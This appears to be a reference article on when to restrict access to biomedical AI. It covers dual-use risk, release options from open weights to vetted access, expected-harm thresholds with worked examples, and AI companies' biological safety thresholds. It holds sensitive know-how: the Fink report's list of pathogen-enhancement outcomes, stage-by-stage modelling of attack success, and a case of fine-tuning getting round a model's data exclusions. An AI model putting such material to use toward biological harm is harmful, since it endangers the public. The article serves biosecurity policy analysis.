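# When to restrict access to high-risk biomedical AI: thresholds, tests and user vetting

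## What is being restricted, and why biology is a special case

Biomedical AI ranges from chatbots that help a student work out why an experiment failed to models that propose proteins unlike any found in nature. Researchers use these systems to find drugs, design vaccines and study disease. A small part of what they can do might also help someone cause a large outbreak, and some developers now withhold that part from the general public. Restricting a capability to users or uses that meet stated conditions is called gating.

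The developer is usually the first to decide whether to restrict access to a model. Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at virology. Vaccine researchers want it because it would shorten their work. The company cannot tell which of its other customers might misuse the model, and it can run only some of the tests needed to determine how much the model would help them cause harm. It still has to choose who gets the model and in what form.

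"High-risk" already has another meaning in health care. In medical-device law, and in the parts of the European Union's AI Act that cover medicine, it mostly refers to systems whose errors could harm patients, such as a scan reader that misses a tumour or a program that gets a dose wrong. The remedy for that risk is proof that the product works. Access restrictions address the risk that someone will misuse a model, such as one that designs proteins, in a way that could harm many people. That risk grows as the model gets better. The Act also exempts AI that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research, so it doesn't cover some of the tools at issue.

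### Dual use in biology

Knowledge or tools are dual use when they serve both beneficial research and deliberate harm. In *AI and biosecurity*, a 2024 policy article in *Science*, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues gave the example of a model that can design a harmless virus to deliver a gene therapy, but could also design a more dangerous one that gets past the immunity a vaccine provides. In *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times in September 2026, Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, said that people working on an antidote or a vaccine use the same information as people building the weapon.

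Cybersecurity tools are also dual-use, since one that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders. Biology is a harder case, partly because the harm could spread further. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people by releasing sarin gas on Tokyo's trains in 1995. The gas harmed only people exposed to it, whereas a contagious agent would keep spreading from person to person after the attack.

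It is also harder to measure. A developer can watch a model break into a test network, but Jasper Götting of SecureBio, which tests models for AI companies, told the same reporters that a comparable finding in biology would typically take costly and slow laboratory work. There are also experiments that nobody should run. Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND pointed out that an evaluator cannot have someone build a bioweapon to see whether the model helps.

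Where experimental evidence is missing, people rely on judgement, and they differ. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience described a case at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). His company and Microsoft had written a report on weaknesses in DNA order screening, and reviewers had to decide how much of it was safe to publish. Each reviewer's opinion reflected their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers tended to have outsized influence, because material was removed until everyone was satisfied.

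One serious argument against any restriction on the models is that an attacker must still turn a design into a living agent. That takes synthetic DNA and laboratory skill, so perhaps governments should put the controls there instead. Bloomfield and colleagues want DNA suppliers to screen their orders but do not think screening is enough. When they wrote, no country required it by law, and they expected some malicious buyers to get past it anyway. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* headline listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, which weakens the first objection. The risk of evasion remains. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, found that screening practice varies a good deal between suppliers and that advances in AI protein design will soon require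 more robust tools.

The need for laboratory skill is a better reason for calm. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI helps mainly with digital tasks, and that the need for hands-on experience remains a substantial barrier in controlled laboratory studies. They also know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that a laboratory then made and tested. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times that scientists do not yet agree on the level of risk. Restricting access is therefore a precaution against a harm of very uncertain size, and it already hinders vaccine researchers.

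### Two kinds of system

General language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, work in ordinary text. A user can ask one to explain a paper, plan an experiment, write analysis code or troubleshoot a procedure. Biological AI tools are trained on biological data, such as sequences or structures, to predict or design biological molecules or systems. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape into which a protein folds. RFdiffusion proposes new proteins that bind a chosen target. Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA and can generate long stretches of genome. Chan and colleagues describe how scientists used the Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses were viable.

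One worry is that language models might let more people do what experts can already do. Another is that biological AI tools might extend what experts can do. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023), Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues expected misuse of these tools to come first from well-resourced and technically competent groups, such as state weapons programmes. They thought more groups could misuse them later, as they became easier to use and language models took over some of the troubleshooting.

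Language models and biological tools also call for different controls. A developer can train a language model to decline a dangerous request because the wording gives some indication of what the user wants. A biological tool typically takes in a sequence or structure and returns another one, or a score. Chan and colleagues write that such models have no representation of intent and cannot refuse. Controls therefore have to be applied outside the model, through decisions about who may run it, what data it is trained on and what happens to its output.

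Biological AI tools can also cost far less to train than the strongest language models, so many more groups can build them. Moulange and colleagues estimated that RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding model, would have cost about $10,000 to train at 2023 prices, compared with a reported cost of about $63 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time. Only a few companies can afford $63 million, while academic laboratories and start-ups all over the world can afford $10,000. Chan and colleagues cite one count of 1,107 biological AI tools across 76 countries. Restrictions at a handful of companies would therefore cover most of the strongest language models but miss most of the biological tools.

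The distinction between the two is becoming less clear. Developers now connect language models to biological software and laboratory robots, so a user can state a goal in plain English and have the model run the tools. Junior researchers have carried out successful gene-editing experiments with one such system, CRISPR-GPT, and Anthropic's Claude has designed proteins on its own that later worked in laboratory tests. Chan and colleagues warn that these combined systems can be more capable than the language model alone, and can give help that the model alone would withhold. A developer who tests only the language model may therefore underestimate what a user can do with the combined system.

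### The release options

A developer whose model may be dangerous has options between publishing it and withholding it entirely. The table lists the options from least to most control. An API (application programming interface) lets people use a model on the developer's servers without having a copy of it.

| Option | Who can use the capability | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
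| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the trained parameters, and anyone they pass them to | Nothing about copies already downloaded |
| Public API | Anyone with an account | Monitor use, close accounts, withdraw the model |
| Public API with some answers refused | Anyone with an account, outside the blocked topics | The same, and move the line between answered and refused |
| Vetted users only | People or institutions that pass a check of identity, purpose or both | The same, and trace misuse to a known person or institution |
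| No release | The developer's own staff, or nobody | Keep full control, while outside researchers get no benefit |

The largest step is from the first row to the second. Chan and colleagues argue that once the weights are public, every other safeguard becomes unenforceable, because monitoring use, revoking access and screening outputs all depend on the developer running the model. For example, the developers of the first version of Evo excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data, then published the weights, as academics normally do. Bloomfield and colleagues report that within weeks, other scientists had modified the model to cover viruses that infect humans. That family of viruses was benign, but the developers had no way to stop another group from adding a harmful one.

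Developers often release their tools openly more out of habit than by choice. In an assessment that Chan and colleagues cite, 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source, and the assessors found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely available it was. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the National Academies workshop that some developers skip journals and preprint servers and post their models on their own websites, so no editor or reviewer sees them first.

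A developer can keep a model public but restrict one subject by having it decline to answer some questions. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic does a version of this with its Fable model, sending most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8, which the company considers safer in those fields. Legitimate virologists get the older model too, a problem that vetting is meant to solve. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run what they call trusted access programmes, and OpenAI has a separate model for life-science research, GPT-Rosalind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that vetting can build on the rules drug companies already follow for handling dangerous material. That works for drug companies but does less for a small university laboratory with no compliance office, and speakers at the National Academies workshop asked that less-resourced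 scientists have a say in designing any such scheme.

The approach in the last row is rare, but even some people who favour openness defend it. Gitter wants open science by default, but accepted that some research might be too harmful to do at all, and that researchers should decide this long before they have anything to publish.

Developers can combine these options. EvolutionaryScale, the start-up behind the protein model ESM3, chooses among measures that include API access, staged release and access for vetted partners only. It can also change the model itself, and it removed millions of viral sequences from ESM3's training data before publishing. Nick Sofroniew of the company told the workshop that the model kept most of its usefulness but got worse at some tasks, such as predicting how well a virus will thrive, which matters to vaccine developers.

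### Thresholds and safeguards

Choosing among these options needs a rule, and three terms in the debate are easy to run together.

A risk threshold is a stated level of expected harm, or of its probability, that someone treats as unacceptable. For example, a government might decide that no single AI release may raise the yearly chance of a major epidemic by more than a small, fixed amount. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards or restrict access. Bloomfield and colleagues sketch one for AI-run laboratories. Evaluators would measure the percentage of steps in making a harmless microbe that the AI can carry out without human help, and compare it with a threshold fixed beforehand. A safeguard is a measure the developer takes to prevent the ability from causing harm, such as filtering answers or checking users' identities.

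A test can't measure the risk of releasing a model, because that risk depends on how many people want to cause an outbreak, what else they have access to and whether someone would stop them. Developers can test what a model does, so in practice capability thresholds stand in for risk thresholds, and AI companies' own policies mostly use capability thresholds. They are a loose substitute, because the same capability can carry different risks. Chan and colleagues rate protein design as a moderate risk by itself, and a higher one when the user can also order DNA or have an automated laboratory do the work.

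A model can therefore cross a capability threshold and still be fit for release. The remaining risk may be acceptable if the safeguards hold, but if the developer publishes the weights, everyone gets the same ability without those safeguards. Bloomfield and colleagues ask that officials set thresholds in advance, make it clear when a model has crossed one, and start from a presumption of openness.

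### Precedents from before AI

Biologists faced a version of this choice long before they had AI to worry about. In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies under the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually known as the Fink report. The committee named seven "experiments of concern" that experts should review before anyone carries them out or publishes them. They were experiments that would:

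- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

The list describes outcomes, regardless of the technique that produces them. Moulange and colleagues saw the official US policy that grew out of this approach as a model for AI, because a definition based on outcomes does not go out of date when the technology changes. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise propose testing whether a biological model could plausibly make a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity.

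US policy followed in stages from 2012. In 2024 the government combined its rules on dual-use research of concern with those on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, meaning pathogens that researchers have altered in ways that could help them cause a pandemic. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaced that combined policy. Federal agencies may no longer fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which covers work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. Work that merely could lead to one of those outcomes must first be reviewed by an independent body. Agencies have up to 180 days to write their guidance, and the existing suspension of this borderline work continues until the guidance is written and the review system is running.

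The new seven partly overlap with Fink's. Weaponisation no longer has a separate entry, and the list now includes making a population more susceptible to an agent and recreating an extinct or eradicated one. The drafters also moved from lists of named agents to a judgement of risk, which raises the same difficulty that AI developers face. Research counts as having the "potential" for a bad outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", as opposed to thinking it possible but highly unlikely. The federal preparedness office, ASPR (2026), calls the result "a single, clear standard" in its summary of the policy. But SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some scientists, including some who want tighter rules, fear the vague wording will complicate matters. Twenty-two years after the Fink report, biologists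 still have no numerical threshold for when a bad outcome is too likely.

The policy does little to restrict AI directly. It applies when researchers propose to make an organism designed on a computer. Purely computational work, including building models and using them to design new forms of biological agents, stays permitted unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House chose instead to have a group of officials from several agencies monitor the field. The binding rules also cover only those who receive or apply for federal money, and the government concedes that it would need new legislation to go further. The policy therefore doesn't restrict how a company releases a biological model if the company trains it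 with its own funds and never makes an organism.

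## Deriving a threshold from expected harm

Some industries have the numerical limits that biology lacks. The US aviation regulator wants no more than one failure per billion flight hours that would prevent a safe flight and landing. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses these examples to argue that AI needs such limits too. AI companies had begun to name capabilities they considered too dangerous to release without safeguards, but had not said how much harm they were willing to accept.

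Koessler and colleagues propose working backwards from the harm. A regulator, or the company if no regulator does so, decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then model how a capability could lead to harm and find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company tests for it. Without this exercise, a capability threshold can be almost arbitrary. They also observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause a catastrophe and neglected how likely that was, which makes a threshold too strict wherever something else would stop the attacker. A company might also tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biology without noticing, because it never measures the two in the same unit. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder to decide after the tests that whatever they found is acceptable.

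They argue, however, that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds without determining them. There are few past incidents on which to base an estimate. The relevant information is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who wants to attack. A company that has to stay under a limit also has a reason to estimate low. Even regulators with long experience disagree about where to set the limit. The yearly probability they accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people varies by a factor of 100,000 between industries and countries. A company might find that its capability threshold allows more risk than its own limit does, and still keep that threshold because the benefits are large or the estimate looks unreliable. That is a fair response to weak evidence, but it gives the company back some of the discretion that the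 limit was supposed to remove.

### From a scenario to an estimate

The step that needs most work is the model connecting a capability to harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a way to build one at the research organisation SaferAI. It has six steps:

1. Choose a few representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
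2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of getting through each step, and the harm if the attack succeeds.
3. Estimate those quantities for a world without AI, using historical cases where they exist.
4. Choose measurable signs of AI ability, usually test scores, that bear on each quantity.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model of a given ability. The improvement over the baseline is the uplift.
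6. Combine the answers into a range for the total harm.

Step 5 converts test scores into estimates of risk. The experts suppose that a given test task is the hardest one a model can reliably do, then estimate how likely an attacker with that model would be to get through a particular step of an attack. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a rough curve relating score to probability. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence, then discusses the answers with the others and revises them. In step 6, a computer draws one value for every quantity from the experts' ranges, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total harm is.

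Working through one scenario can take up to a month of part-time effort from people who know both AI and the kind of attack, so Murray and colleagues also tried using language models to simulate the experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop paper from September 2026, still lists work on the method among the small number of publications on which the field is based.

SaferAI has tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, where the companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), could draw on threat intelligence and past cases. Two of the method's simplifications matter more in biology. The model assumes that the number of attackers doesn't rise as their chances of success improve, though better odds might well tempt more people to try. The experts' ranges also describe uncertainty about the average outcome, so the method probably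 understates the risk when a few outcomes, such as a large epidemic, are far worse than the average. Murray and colleagues advise modelling those extremes separately.

### Attempts, success and harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, applied the six steps to biology. They wanted a common floor, meaning a minimum threshold that every company would adopt and outsiders could check. Their basic formula is:

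expected harm per year = N × P × h

Expected annual harm is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm when one does. Analysts calculate it with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. They then multiply that difference by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for public API access and less than 1 for vetted access. It can be more than 1 for open weights because the developer's safeguards no longer hold.

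Anterola and colleagues calculated that, for cyber risks, a gate would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added damage under $1 billion a year. This figure depends on release multipliers that they guessed. They offer it as a target for auditors to check against and don't claim that any existing gate meets it.

A biological attack has several stages and the attacker has to get through all of them, so P is a product:

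P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance of getting through one stage, given success at the stages before it. Sometimes an attacker can get through a stage by any of several routes, and fails only if every route fails. If the routes have chances r₁, r₂ and so on, and are independent, the chance for that stage is:

p = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × …

If there are two independent routes past a stage, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.75%, nearly twice the chance for a single route. Anterola and colleagues warn that an analyst who treats such a stage as a single obstacle will underestimate the risk.

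They also argue from the product that even very large help from language models may not raise P by much, because the models help most at the stages where the main obstacle is information, while the stages that need materials or hands-on skill remain very hard. This is a more formal version of the reassuring argument about laboratory skill, and it can be checked with simple arithmetic.

### A worked example

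Suppose an attack has four stages, A to D, with chances of success of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. These numbers are invented. Stage A mainly involves finding information, and stage D is the hardest. Multiplying the four chances gives an overall chance of 0.0009, or nine successes in 10,000 attempts.

| Stage | Chance of getting through | Overall chance if this stage's chance doubles | Overall chance if this stage becomes certain |
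|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Cannot double | 0.10% (1.1 times the original) |
| B | 0.2 | 0.18% (2 times) | 0.45% (5 times) |
| C | 0.1 | 0.18% (2 times) | 0.90% (10 times) |
| D | 0.05 | 0.18% (2 times) | 1.80% (20 times) |

Doubling the chance at stage B, C or D doubles the total, however hard the other stages are. The chance at stage A can't double, because a probability can't exceed 1, and making it certain raises the total by only a ninth. Murray and colleagues applied the same logic in their cyber work, saving effort by not estimating uplift for any step with a baseline chance above 85%.

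So help with information matters little if almost everyone gets through that stage anyway, however hard the remaining stages are. If stage B were also mainly about information, a chatbot that doubled the chance of passing it would double the total probability, even if D stayed at 0.05. Anterola and colleagues correctly describe the total as bounded by the hardest stage, since it can never exceed 0.05. But the total is about 55 times smaller than 0.05, so it could rise substantially before reaching that limit.

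The result also depends on the baseline. The 0.9 at stage A may already include help from AI. If the chance was 0.3 before chatbots existed, AI has tripled the total, yet a developer comparing its new model with last year's would find almost no change. Anterola and colleagues set their baseline before generative AI. This is hard to reconcile with their view that, because models have reached the top of the tests for the information stages, gains at those stages leave P unchanged. A top score shows that the model knows the answers, but not what share of users would get through the stage with the model or how many would have done so without it.

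A better argument for discounting this kind of help is that each stage also filters out people without the skill to continue. If a chatbot gets unskilled people through B, the people who arrive at C and D will be less able on average, so the chances there will fall and the total will less than double. Only studies that follow people through several stages can show how much less. Small gains also compound. Making A certain and raising the chances at B, C and D by half each would multiply the total by 3.75, although the chance at no single stage would have doubled.

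### Ratios and amounts

A ratio test, such as checking for a doubling, can rank two dangers in the wrong order. A doubling is still a natural threshold, and Anthropic has used one as a warning sign in its own trials.

If the attackers in the example are novices, a model that doubles their chance of success from 0.0009 to 0.0018 fails a test that allows anything less than a doubling. Suppose a group of experts has chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 at the four stages, or 0.18 overall. A model that raises their chance at the last stage from 0.5 to 0.7 brings the total to 0.252. This is only 1.4 times the baseline, so the model passes, but it adds 0.072 to the chance that each attempt succeeds, 80 times as much as the novices gained. If each success did the same harm, the two models would be equally dangerous only if the novices made 80 times as many attempts as the experts.

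Koessler and colleagues want limits on added risk to be set in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

A ratio is practical because N and h cancel out if AI changes only P, so nobody has to estimate how many people will attack or how many would die. This is especially helpful in biology, where both numbers are hard to estimate. But without them, the ratio can't show whether the added harm is large enough to matter, and it is the same for open weights as for a tightly vetted service.

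A ratio measured on laboratory tasks is an even less direct measure of outbreak risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which AI made people five times as successful at laboratory work. They associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

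### A decision rule

A limit on risk still leaves out what a restriction costs. The following rule is this reference's own, and builds on the trade-offs that Koessler and colleagues describe: restrict a capability when the harm averted exceeds the benefit lost plus the cost of the gate. In symbols, and assuming that AI changes only the chance of success:

N × h × ΔP × (1 − s) > B + C

ΔP is what the model adds to the chance that an attempt succeeds. s is the release multiplier under the gate, so 1 − s is the share of the added harm that the gate prevents, compared with a public API. B is the benefit lost because legitimate users are refused or delayed, and C is the cost of running the checks. Harm, B and C have to be in the same unit and cover the same period, and the choice of period affects the result. A year suits company planning, but Koessler and colleagues note that a weapons project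 may take several years.

Suppose there is one attempt a year and a success would kill 10,000 people. The model that doubles the novices' chance adds nine expected deaths a year if anyone can use it. A gate that removes 90% of the exposure averts 8.1 of them. If refusals and delays do harm equivalent to three deaths a year and the checks add the equivalent of one more, the developer should restrict access. If the gate removes only 40% of the exposure, it averts 3.6 deaths and isn't worth having. If the vaccine research it delays would have saved ten lives a year, even the gate that removes 90% does more harm than good.

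The rule can also be turned around to give a capability threshold:

ΔP > (B + C) ÷ (N × h × (1 − s))

With the good gate and the same costs, the developer should restrict access once the model adds more than about 0.00044 to the chance of success, bringing the total to roughly 1.5 times the baseline of 0.0009. If there is one attempt every ten years instead of every year, the threshold rises to about six times the baseline. The right ratio therefore depends heavily on how many people try, which no test of the model can measure.

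Safety regulators often demand more than this. Many set two limits, and risk above the higher one is unacceptable whatever the benefit. Between the limits, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, so a precaution can be required even when it costs somewhat more than it saves. Critics call this approach vague and say it stifles innovation.

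### Errors that cannot be undone

A wrong release is harder to correct than a wrong restriction, because a developer can lift an unnecessary restriction a month later but can never recall published weights. The rule as written wrongly treats the two errors as equally easy to correct.

Suppose open weights triple the exposure in the example, so that the model adds 27 expected deaths a year, and people go on using it for five years. Publishing then leads to 135 deaths. Keeping the gate for those five years leads to the equivalent of about 25, counting the harm the gate itself causes and the misuse it fails to stop. Now suppose the developer isn't sure the model adds any risk, but expects a study to find out within six months. Waiting for the study does harm equivalent to two deaths if the model proves harmless, and saves about 110 lives if it proves dangerous. The developer should therefore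 wait if it thinks there is more than about a 2% chance that the model is dangerous.

Koessler and colleagues likewise recommend a wider margin of safety where the harm is larger and harder to reverse. Some regulators build such a margin into their numerical limits. The Dutch nuclear limit allows a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 10 people, but only a 1 in 10 million chance per year of one that kills 100. An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be 100 times less likely, whereas under a plain expected-harm calculation it would need to be only ten times less likely.

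This reasoning can be pushed too far, because a patient's death while a drug is delayed is also irreversible. The six-month wait does little harm only if a study is coming that could settle the question. In biology there may be no such study, in which case a temporary restriction becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should. A developer who restricts access on these grounds should say in advance what result would lead it to lift the restriction.

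### Why biology has a target and no number

Anterola and colleagues propose a floor for cyberattacks that evaluators can apply now. It uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model crosses the floor when, within a fixed computing budget, it completes the whole attack often enough to rule out a true success rate of zero. None of the models released before 2026 had completed the attack, but two released in April 2026 have. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten.

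They found no equivalent in biology. A suitable test would have to cover the whole chain of stages, be trusted by the wider research community, and be hard enough to tell strong models apart. No existing test meets all three requirements. They also assigned no values to N or h for biology, so their formula gives no figure for expected deaths.

They could only specify what a floor would look like. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates into the ratio of the chance of success with AI to the chance without it. The floor would apply if the 90th percentile of the simulated ratios exceeded a level fixed beforehand. If that level were 2, AI would have to at least double the chance of success in more than one simulation in ten. The uplift would also have to be concentrated at the stages where materials and hands-on skill are the obstacle.

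Nobody has yet produced the estimates for those stages. Biosecurity researchers have long asked experts about hypothetical attacks, but RAND's exercise compared whole attack plans without scoring the stages, and outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's trials. A consortium led by the research group FAR.AI, with SaferAI leading the risk modelling, is now working on the problem in connection with the EU's AI Act.

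Even with those estimates, the target would have weaknesses. It is a ratio, so it would miss the model that helps the experts in the example. It excludes the information stages, which is justified only if people were already getting through them without AI. And because it uses the 90th percentile, wider disagreement among the experts giving the estimates makes it more likely to apply, even if their central estimate stays the same. A cautious regulator might want that, though the floor would then partly reflect a lack of knowledge about the risk.

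### Is it only structured opinion?

Anterola and colleagues concede much of the objection that this method presents guesses as measurements. In cybersecurity, they write, analysts can correct a bad estimate against records of real attacks, but in biology nobody has observed any of the three quantities in the formula. They describe the numbers for each stage as "structured expert priors rather than empirical posteriors", meaning informed beliefs that no outcome has yet tested.

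In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated how much AI could raise the risk of an attack by an individual or very small group starting an epidemic. He supposed that AI enabled a further 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work and also gave competent help with planning. He estimated that, without further safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. His ranges are so wide that the top of the range without AI (1.4%) is higher than his central estimate with it. Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates were 0.1% without the AI help and 0.6% with it.

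A larger survey produced similar estimates. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 forecasters estimated the yearly risk of any human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical levels of ability. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but people who read the same papers can be wrong together. Murray and colleagues likewise say of their own checks that two methods can give the same wrong answer.

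Evidence constrains these opinions a little. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. For instance, thirty years without a successful attack would make a rate above 10% a year hard to believe. But that record would barely help distinguish a true rate of 0.15% from one of 1%, and it would be even less useful for estimating the risk in a future where attackers have better models.

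Researchers can also test some of the intermediate steps. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict the results of a controlled trial of laboratory skills. After seeing the results, most of them slightly lowered their forecasts of a large outbreak, and their estimates moved closer together, so these opinions do respond to evidence. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction, were more accurate than the experts in biosecurity and virology, which is awkward for any method that relies on specialists.

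The objection is strong enough to rule out an automatic trigger. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten can't settle a close case, and a company could easily adjust it to fall on whichever side of the threshold it preferred. But a developer without an estimate still has to release the model or restrict it, and either choice implies a view of the risk that nobody else can inspect. Rough numbers can also be enough when the case isn't close. If AI reached the level Righetti describes, an effective gate that imposed little burden would satisfy the decision rule across nearly all of his range, while one that seriously slowed vaccine research might satisfy it in only part of the range. This won't persuade anyone who thinks the whole range is too high, but they can say which of his six inputs they would change.

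## The thresholds AI companies have written

AI companies state their biological thresholds in words, without the probabilities and death counts that Righetti estimated. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic has CB-1, for help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2, for help with new ones. Google DeepMind has a single level, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) uplift level 1.

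The companies revise these documents often. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, the fifth version in under five months. OpenAI's first framework dates from December 2023, and the wording of High and Critical comes from the second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said it was doing so because models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023. It was still using the old levels in September, when it released GPT-6 Astra.

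### The wording compared

The table sets out the thresholds as Anterola and colleagues collected them in July 2026, together with Anthropic's revision of CB-2 in May.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with what | Towards what harm | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Safeguards before release |
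| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model does the work alone | Not stated | A highly dangerous new threat, or the whole production process without a human | Safeguards during development too |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated | Weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | A convincing argument that catastrophic misuse has not become significantly more likely |
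| Anthropic CB-2, until May 2026 | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Not stated | Damage far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | The same |
| Anthropic CB-2, since May 2026 | Anyone for whom the model could replace world-leading specialists | The specialists themselves | Developing a novel weapon from start to finish | The same |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Not stated | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A safety case, meaning a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, reviewed before general release |

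The three lower thresholds describe roughly the same person, someone with limited training who wants to make a known weapon. Google's wording refers to resources but not skill, so it could cover an experienced virologist with a small budget. A model that helped only that virologist would not reach OpenAI's High threshold. People with such skill may well be among those who try to make a weapon. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use "could support biological weapons development", although that wording does not establish what they intended.

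It is also unclear how many novices a model has to help to reach OpenAI's High threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the site AI Lab Watch, argues that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 10,000 novices tried, the first reading would mean one success and the second 10,000, so the expected harm would differ by a factor of 10,000.

OpenAI is the only one of the three to date its baseline, which is the tools available in 2021. Those tools predate ChatGPT, so the baseline doesn't include help from chatbots. But Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI also considers "marginal risk", which depends on what other developers do. If a rival releases something equally dangerous, OpenAI's own model adds less risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that measuring risk against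 competitors could let standards fall across the industry.

Google's threshold is the closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold but stay below Google's if Google thought few people would attempt an attack. However, Google doesn't put a number on "severe", so an outsider can't repeat the calculation.

None of this wording requires a company to limit a model to vetted users, so it can choose other safeguards and leave the model open to everyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that its members' frameworks list general safeguards, such as training models to refuse harmful requests and monitoring what users ask, but do not specify which suit biology.

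Meta's main test in its 2025 framework was whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. If so, and if Meta could not reduce the risk, it would stop developing the model. If the model gave significant help but did not make the whole scenario possible, Meta would hold back its release. xAI's 2025 framework instead set a numerical limit, under which its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. This limit is easier to check than any threshold in the table, but it measures how well a model refuses, so a very dangerous model with good refusals would pass.

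### Acting without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Its policy at the time required these safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that could substantially help people with a basic science background obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 was this capable, but its *System card* (2025) records that the company could not rule it out. In a press report reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that in internal tests Opus 4 had advised novices more effectively than earlier models had.

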